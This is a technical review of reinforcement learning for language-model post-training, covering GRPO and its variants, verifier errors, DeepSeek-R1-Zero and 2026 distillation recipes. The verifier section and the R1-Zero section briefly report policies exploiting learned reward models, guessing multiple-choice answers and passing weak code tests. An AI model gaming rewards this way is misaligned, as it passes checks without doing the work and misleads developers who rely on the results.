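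$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The developer can sample a few responses, find the change to the model's parameters that makes each one more likely, and weight that change by the response's reward.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this update raises the probability of correct responses but never directly lowers that of wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline from every reward allows it to do both, and a good baseline also makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ zero. The update makes a response more likely when its advantage, the reward minus the baseline, is positive and less likely when it is negative.

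Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Predicting the reward is also hard when the policy reasons at length, since the policy may later reverse what it has written. GRPO drops the value model and uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

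The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but came close to it when tuned to rely as little as possible on the value model's predictions partway through a response. GRPO's benefit was therefore mostly that it needed fewer computing resources and less tuning.

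### One training step with eight rollouts

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_8$, for the earlier question about prime numbers, and two of them reach the right answer. These two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

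The eight rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, about +1.73, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433$, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. All tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so if a wrong solution starts with five sound steps, training makes those steps less likely along with the mistake.

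The advantages depend only on how many of the eight rollouts are correct:

| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rewards of 1 and −1 would give exactly the same advantages, because the normalization cancels any shift or change of scale.

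The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such groups are common with hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Even with 64 rollouts per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, 53% of groups would contain none.

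### The clipped update

GRPO then changes the weights to increase

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

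The expectation is over prompts and groups of rollouts, and $\ell_i$ is the contribution of rollout $i$, averaged over its tokens. Rollout $i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the rollouts. The clip function keeps the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.

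Developers usually split a large batch of rollouts into minibatches and update the weights after each one, so from the second update on, the model differs from the one that generated the rollouts. Multiplying by the ratio corrects for this difference, a technique called importance sampling. At the first update, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the reward part of the update is an ordinary policy gradient.

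Suppose a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.30 under the old policy. The objective increases as this probability rises to 0.36 and is flat beyond that, so the token contributes no further gradient. If the token were in a wrong rollout instead, its gradient would disappear once the probability fell to 0.24. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when an update would reverse a move in the wrong direction. For example, if other updates have lowered the probability of the correct rollout's token to 0.10, the objective still pushes it back up.

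Clipping limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go, because the clip range resets with each new batch. The KL penalty limits the policy's distance from the reference policy. GRPO estimates the KL divergence for each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The estimate is zero if the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 if training has doubled the token's probability, and 0.31 if training has halved it.

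*DeepSeekMath* used a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.04$. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek reduced the weight to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement. Many later methods omit the penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops it because training with a rule-based verifier, unlike training with a learned reward model, does not need it, and because dropping it saves the reference policy's memory and computation.

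### How verifiers work and how they err

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek excluded proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

A verifier can reject a correct answer, for instance if the stored answer is 0.5 and the model writes $\frac{1}{2}$ in a format the program does not recognize. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, avoids most such errors by having a language model rewrite questions so that the answers are integers. If the original answer has the form $\frac{a+\sqrt{b}}{c}$, the new question asks for $a+b+c$. But this can let wrong answers through, because different numbers, such as $\frac{1+\sqrt{5}}{2}$ and $\frac{2+\sqrt{3}}{3}$, can both become 8.

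A model can also earn a reward for a wrong solution by guessing the answer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes removing true-or-false questions and turning multiple-choice questions into open ones. DeepSeek kept 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a random guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time.

GRPO's normalization makes some of these errors worse. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the two correct rollouts in the example, that rollout's advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the verifier accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Even a verifier that seldom makes mistakes can therefore mislead training on the hardest questions, where accepted answers are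 rare and get a high weight.

For code, an invalid test can reject correct programs, while a weak set of tests can accept broken ones. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how the team built tests for more than 7,600 competition problems whose official tests were not public. A language model wrote programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones to catch slow code. The team then ran correct human submissions and discarded any test that one of these failed. From the remaining tests, it selected those that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

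In a tool-using task, a rollout contains the model's text, its tool calls and their results. The verifier usually checks only the outcome. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, a rule-based verifier gives one reward to the whole rollout. MiniMax's software tasks start from real bug reports on GitHub. The model works in an isolated copy of the project and earns a positive reward if its repair passes all the relevant tests. Failed tests, crashes and compilation errors earn zero or a negative reward. A test that expects a specific error message could reject a sound repair, and a repair that breaks something no test covers would still pass.

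Many developers add small rewards for format or length, which can determine the advantages when the main reward is the same for every rollout. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, and the four shortest earn a bonus of 0.01. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short wrong answers have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. This gap is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in a group with four of each. *EFRame* (2025) warns of this effect and uses plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible.

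### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of this kind of training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues trained it from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between tags. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. They didn't use a learned reward model for reasoning because they had seen policies exploit such models during long training runs.

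Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Accuracy jumped when the limit rose.

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students. Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. The average human competitor scored about 38%. The whole gain came from reinforcement learning, since there was no supervised stage. The starting score also helps explain why training could begin, because on a question that a model answers correctly 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one correct one.

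DeepSeek-V3 Base's training data included text from as late as July 2024, after the AIME took place. The team filtered out passages that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with test questions, but noted that paraphrases could get past the filter. Better evidence comes from R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on China's 2024 national high school olympiad, which took place after the cutoff.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and met the requirements of only 46.6% of prompts in an instruction-following test. DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1, the model it intended for users.

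As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer responses and checked its own work more often. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had developed new strategies. However, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 Base on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used these phrases more often, but the responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

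### Correcting for length and difficulty

Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO itself can make responses longer. The formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length $|y_i|$, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This favors long wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

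Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias. It changes the average size of the advantages on a question with pass rate $p$ from $2p(1-p)$ to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A question that one rollout in 16 gets right then has 48% as much weight as one that half the rollouts get right, instead of 23%. Very easy questions gain weight in the same way.

Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. In the example with two correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from growing longer and longer, without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to score 43.3% on AIME 2024, in 27 hours on eight GPUs.

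### Keeping responses varied and groups mixed

*DAPO* reports that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored only 30% on AIME 2024 after training with plain GRPO. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same model. A set of changes raised the 30% score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used.

Responses to the same question became nearly identical during training, which left little to compare. DAPO attributes this partly to clipping. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise by at most 20% in one batch, so a token at 0.9 can reach 1, but a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012. Unusual but useful continuations therefore become more likely only slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because a looser one could let the probabilities of rare tokens fall to zero.

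DAPO also deals with groups that are all right or all wrong, which become more common as the model masters its questions. It discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This technique, called dynamic sampling, was the last change added to DAPO and raised accuracy from 42% to 50%. But with 16 rollouts, a hard question that the model gets right 1% of the time has an 85% chance of being discarded each time it comes up. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for narrowing training to questions of middling difficulty, and instead varies the number of rollouts per question.

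DAPO makes two other changes, both related to length. It gives every token in a group equal weight, so a long response counts for more than a short one and its repetitive passages receive a full penalty. It also leaves responses that hit the length limit out of the loss, since their reasoning may have been sound. This raised accuracy from 30% to 36%. A later change added a penalty that grows gradually as a response nears the limit.

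DAPO has no KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. As the title of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) suggests, the three methods differ in how they handle the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO divides by it but discards groups in which it is zero.

### Which tokens count, and how much

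Clipping removes a token from the rest of the updates on a batch once its ratio has moved too far. MiniMax found that this often happened to words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which were rare in the base model but often mark a point where the reasoning changes direction. Their ratios were already high after the first update, so they could miss the rest of the 16 rounds of updates that MiniMax made on each batch. Raising the upper limit on the ratio, as DAPO does, helped less in this setting.

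*MiniMax-M1* introduced clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), which limits the weight of a token but never removes its gradient. Each token contributes

$$\text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t}, \rho_{\max})\big)\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the cap and sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. Suppose a token in a correct rollout has risen from 0.01 to 0.03, a ratio of 3. GRPO would ignore it in further updates on that batch. CISPO with a cap of 2 would keep pushing it up with a weight of 2. The cap makes the gradient slightly biased, but CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half the training steps.

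Alibaba's Qwen team made a different change. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling. The correction works by averaging over many samples, but GRPO has only one sample for each position in a rollout, so the token ratios mostly add noise. Over a long response the noise accumulates, and the team saw it lead to collapses from which training did not recover. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response:

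$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays close to 1. The team set the upper clipping limit at 1.0004, which still allows the probability of a 1,000-token response to grow by 49% in one batch. When a response passes the limit, GSPO drops the whole response. GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same amount of compute.

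The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated by the same response. Token probabilities then jumped for reasons that had little to do with the reward. The team had previously recorded which experts the old policy used and forced the new policy to use the same ones. GSPO made this unnecessary.

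This explanation of GSPO's benefit may still be wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training the same kind of Qwen model with and without GSPO's importance weights, keeping the clipping both times. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses rather than from a better correction by the weights.

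Rounding errors can also make the ratios inaccurate. Developers generate rollouts with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. MiniMax found that this mismatch kept rewards from rising. It fixed it by computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99.

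### ScaleRL and predictable training

Each of these papers tested its method in its own setting. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared many of the choices on one model with 8 billion parameters, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted each run with a curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

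Here $R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out questions after an amount of compute $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $R_{\max}$ is the ceiling the run approaches. The run has made half of its total gain when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, the run has made 80% of its gain at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The curve shows separately how fast a method learns and the ceiling its performance approaches. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings. GSPO and CISPO both had a substantially higher ceiling than DAPO's loss, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. Using 32-bit precision in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It made little difference whether the advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all, so the difficulty bias that Liu and colleagues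 identified had little effect here.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which uses CISPO, has no KL penalty and leaves out groups with identical rewards. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000. A developer can therefore compare recipes in shorter runs and train only the best one at full scale.

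These predictions are for new questions from the same mathematics dataset and extend only two to three times beyond the fitted data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found similar limits. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. The curve usually leveled off only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that point, a simpler formula in which the pass rate rises with the logarithm of compute fitted about as well.

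### Versions in use in 2026

MiniMax continued to use CISPO. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using it to train models for long tasks with tools. The weights are capped and have a lower limit of zero. Each training sample pairs one action by the model with the state it acted in, so the model does not have to learn to predict what its tools will return. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) also uses CISPO and cites Khatri and colleagues' results as the reason.

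Other 2026 work uses different versions. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents to review scientific papers and answer reviews, uses GSPO for its stability with mixture-of-experts models. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* keeps the original formula, including its token ratios and division by the standard deviation, except for the KL penalty. How to weight tokens is still an open problem. In November 2026, *Regularized Score Centering* proposed a further correction and used CISPO's capped weights and PPO-style clipping as baselines.

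## Which methods do published frontier recipes use?

The leading open recipes of 2024 used DPO, but almost none have used it since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Reinforcement learning took its place, mostly with verifiers and increasingly with graders as well. In 2026, many developers began training a specialist model for each domain and then merging the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). The training signal in MOPD comes from the specialists' token probabilities, so this stage needs neither preference labels nor a verifier.

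### Twelve recipes from 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked together on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, list the stages of the best-known recipes in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). Their lists supply the rows below for InstructGPT, Llama 3, Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The other rows rely mainly on the developers' reports: *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

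| Model | Date | Stages | DPO | Reward model or grader | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mar 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO | – | Reward model | – |
| Llama 3 | Jul 2024 | Six rounds of reward model, filtering, SFT and DPO | Yes | Reward model, as a filter | – |
| Tülu 3 | Nov 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on filtered rollouts, final RL | – | Reward models, in the final RL | Yes |
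| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | RL on six specialists, SFT on their outputs, one mixed GRPO run | – | – | Yes |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Jan 2026 | SFT, specialists, MOPD | – | Grader with rubrics | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | SFT, joint RL on text and images | – | – | Yes |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | SFT, reasoning RL, agentic RL, general RL | – | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Apr 2026 | More than ten specialists, MOPD | – | Grader with rubrics | Yes, in the specialists |
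| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Jun 2026 | SFT, RLVR, two rounds of MOPD | – | Reward model, for the chat specialist | Yes |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Jun 2026 | RL on three specialists, SFT on their outputs, final RL | – | Human preference signals | Yes |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Oct 2026 | SFT, one large GRPO run, MOPD | – | Grader | Yes |

A dash means only that the source lists no such method. Lambert and Timbers give each recipe a line or two, and their entry for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists distillation directly after SFT, although NVIDIA describes a large RLVR stage in between. A dash in a row based only on their survey is therefore weak evidence that the recipe omits the method. They also list the tasks used to train Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 but not the rewards, so the "yes" for RLVR in those two rows is inferred from tasks such as coding and reasoning. The entry on R1's reward models comes from Guo and colleagues, who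 added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage.

InstructGPT set the pattern of SFT, reward modeling and then reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Meta kept the reward model but dropped the reinforcement learning. In each round, it sampled several responses to every prompt, kept those the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on them and then ran DPO. Each new round started from the best models of the previous one. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute reduced the process to SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

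With R1, large-scale RLVR became the main source of improvement, while SFT prepared the model for RLVR and refined the results. No recipe in the table from R1 onward lists DPO, but the Allen Institute kept it for Olmo 3 in late 2025, and a few other developers of smaller models still use it.

DeepSeek trained six specialist models for V3.2, used their outputs as SFT data for one general model, and finished with a GRPO run on mixed tasks. For V4, it replaced the mixed run with on-policy distillation. Developers give different reasons for training specialists. Xiaomi describes a see-saw effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. NVIDIA found that each new kind of task in a mixed RLVR run left fewer samples per batch for the rest. Lambert and Timbers add that separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

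A lab can combine specialist models without on-policy distillation. Microsoft trained three, one for science and mathematics, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, it then merged them by SFT and ran a final round of reinforcement learning to reduce needless refusals and improve safety and style. The survey also lists no MOPD stage for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 or Zhipu's GLM-5.

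### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, step by step

MOPD, which Xiaomi introduced under this name with MiMo-V2-Flash, works as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on general examples.
2. It makes several copies and trains each one for a single domain, usually by SFT and then reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's domains were search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.
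3. A general model, the student, generates a rollout for a prompt. The developer passes this rollout to the specialist for the prompt's domain.
4. The specialist writes nothing itself. It computes the probability that it would have given to each token of the student's rollout.
5. An update makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one.

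For a specialist $\pi_T$ and a student $\pi_\theta$, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is

$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose that, on the question about prime numbers, the student lists all eight primes correctly but then writes 75 instead of 77. If the student gave the token "75" a probability of 0.40 and the mathematics specialist gives it 0.02, the token's advantage is $\log 0.05$, about −3.0. If the student gave the correct token "17" a probability of 0.50 and the specialist gives it 0.95, the token's advantage is about +0.64. Tokens to which both models assign the same probability have an advantage of zero. In the earlier GRPO example, with two correct rollouts out of eight, every token of this rollout, including the correct list of primes, would have had an advantage of −0.58.

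This method can reuse most of the software for GRPO. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes it as a one-line change that replaces the group-relative advantage with this log-ratio. The student also doesn't need a group of rollouts for comparison. NVIDIA used one rollout per prompt and found no benefit from more.

The average of $-\hat A_t$ over the student's own tokens is the KL divergence from the student to the specialist, so MOPD training pulls the student's distribution toward the specialist's. The KL-penalized objective behind preference theory similarly pulls the policy toward the optimal policy $\pi^*$. If a specialist had reached $\pi^*$ for its reward, a student that matched it would maximize the same objective without receiving the reward. Real specialists fall short of the optimum, and developers train many of them without a KL penalty, so the equivalence is only rough.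 Still, a student can learn from a verifier or from people's preferences through a specialist, and it inherits the specialist's mistakes in the same way. For example, if the mathematics specialist had given "75" a high probability, this stage would not have corrected it.

### One token or the whole vocabulary?

The formula for $\hat A_t$ uses only the token that the student wrote. A developer can instead compare the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. DeepSeek did this for V4 because it found that the single-token estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable. Storing more than 100,000 probabilities per position would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores the specialist's internal state at each position and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

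NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion. In its early experiments, matching the specialist's whole distribution, or just its most likely tokens, did not improve results and was consistently worse on some agentic benchmarks. NVIDIA suspects that the specialist's full distribution is unreliable at points in a rollout that the specialist would rarely reach. The single-token version evaluates only the token the student chose.

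Later developers are divided in the same way. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only the probability of the sampled token, while *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the full vocabulary. In November 2026, *Micius-Flash* (2026) described a compromise that keeps the specialist's 32 most likely tokens and adds the probabilities of the rest together. It also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so the average at each position is weighted by the specialist's probabilities. This penalizes the student most for giving a low probability to tokens the specialist would often write.

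How to choose and weight the specialists is another open problem, which *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies as common to all these recipes. Specialists are trained on different kinds of feedback, and their learned behaviors can conflict. Xiaomi and NVIDIA also use an earlier copy of the student as one of the teachers. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), this copy has a 10% share, to keep the student from drifting in areas that no specialist covers.

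### How much the student learns from the specialists

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives scores for each stage, which allow a comparison between the student and the specialists:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLVR | After MOPD | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
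| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

On software bugs, distillation closed 88% of the gap between the student and the specialist. On command-line tasks, the student overtook the specialist, possibly because it had also learned from a specialist in office work. On Humanity's Last Exam, distillation closed only 17% of the gap.

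NVIDIA attributes the poor result to the source of the reasoning specialist's advantage, which was further large-scale SFT on DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. MOPD can only adjust the probabilities of tokens that the student generates, so a line of reasoning that the student almost never starts gets almost no training. This is the kind of coverage problem that preference theory describes.

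A small amount of SFT can help by making the student's rollouts more like the specialist's. NVIDIA tested a short warm-up on the specialists' training data before MOPD. The BrowseComp score after distillation was 44.4 with the warm-up and 33.0 without it. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

Long tasks make coverage harder because each wrong step takes the student further from what the specialist would have done. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi therefore had the student write only one turn in many of these tasks, starting from a history taken from a specialist or a demonstration. NVIDIA also used single-turn rollouts for most agentic tasks, mainly because long ones made training inefficient.

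For MiMo-V2-Flash, the method worked best with specialists that had gone through reinforcement learning. The student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the mathematics specialist's 93.9. On BrowseComp, where the best specialist came from SFT, the student rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, below the specialist's 51.7. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ. *Train4Merge* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison between specialists trained from the same starting model by SFT and by reinforcement learning. The two kinds had comparable scores, but those trained by reinforcement learning were better teachers.

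MOPD isn't clearly better than merging specialists by SFT, as DeepSeek did for V3.2. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared the two methods on a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When the specialists were the same size as the student, both methods recovered nearly all of the specialists' performance. With specialists of 8 billion parameters, SFT recovered 99% on one set of agentic tasks and MOPD only 73%. But SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, and MOPD by 3.3. A developer that wants one model for everything may accept MOPD's weaker transfer to avoid the larger loss on other tasks. The student was hundreds of times smaller than DeepSeek-V4, so the tradeoff may differ at full scale.

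### Is RLVR's own share changing?

Some developers now leave verifiers out of the last stage. When merging seven specialists into Motif 3, its developer switched off the programs that normally grade rollouts, so that their rewards could not affect the update. Upstage, which merged twelve specialists into Solar Open 2, used the KL divergence as the only objective. NVIDIA also used no verifier at this stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

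Xiaomi kept the verifier when training MiMo-V2-Flash. By default, the model's advantage is the log-ratio plus a constant times the advantage from an outcome reward, computed with GRPO, for example. The outcome term rewards the student for a correct answer even when the specialist teacher assigns it a low probability, so the student can become better than the teacher. Xiaomi used the same combination for MiMo-V2.5.

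Recipes that no longer use verifiers in the last stage usually still train their specialists with RLVR. DeepSeek trained every V4 specialist with SFT and then GRPO. NVIDIA trained its software specialist to repair code in a real project, with a reward of 1 or 0 from hidden tests. The distilled student then learned from the outcome of those tests without running them.

Specialists are also trained with methods other than RLVR. NVIDIA trained its search specialist by SFT alone and its chat specialist by RLHF, with a reward model that compares two responses at a time. DeepSeek trained its specialists on hard-to-verify tasks using a grader that follows rubrics. MOPD can combine the specialists' skills in one model, including skills for which nobody has written a verifier. It may therefore reduce how much RLVR shapes the final model relative to other methods, even if developers spend more on RLVR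 than before.

RLVR's share of the Nemotron 3 Ultra recipe depends heavily on the measure. A verifier gives one number for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, while distillation gives 10,000, so RLVR would account for almost none of the training signals. But NVIDIA used 8,192 rollouts per step in the RLVR stage and 1,024 in the distillation stage, MOPD. RLVR raised scores more than MOPD did on customer service and less on software bugs, though much of MOPD's gain on software bugs came from a specialist that had trained on verifiable rewards.

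MiMo-V2.6 is evidence against a general move away from RLVR. Xiaomi had introduced MOPD nine months earlier, but it built this recipe around a single GRPO run, described in a chapter titled "You Only RL Once". Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, and the run for the larger model cost $2.6 million. Coding made up 68% of the tasks. The model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. Xiaomi then used distillation to add skills for which reliable rewards are hard to design, such as game development and scientific research. The finished model scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, so its gain on that benchmark came from reinforcement learning.

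Even this run used more than verifiers. Aesthetic design made up 13% of the tasks, and a grader compared coding solutions that had all passed their tests and gave the better ones more credit. NVIDIA used MOPD for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the smaller Lightning. So developers have not settled whether to merge specialists or train one model on everything, but reinforcement learning is central to both approaches.

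### Why did DPO disappear?

Lambert and Timbers partly disagreed about the reason in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a June 2026 episode of Lambert's Interconnects podcast.

Lambert hypothesizes that DPO is less necessary in cleaner pipelines. The SFT data for Olmo 3 came largely from other developers' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek. Their responses were quite different from what the Olmo base model would have written, so SFT left the model with what he calls "rough edges", which DPO helped to smooth. When a developer generates SFT data with its own recent models, the mismatch is smaller and DPO has less to improve. Lambert still thinks DPO is a cheap way to get gains for a team building its first recipe.

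Timbers suspects that fashion played a part as well as evidence. He pointed out that RLHF has also gone out of fashion, yet NVIDIA reported large gains from an RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. He thinks some changes to recipes may reflect popularity more than rigorous experiments. Similarly, Lambert expects that running DPO on verifier-labeled pairs would work but finds it "intellectually less appealing".

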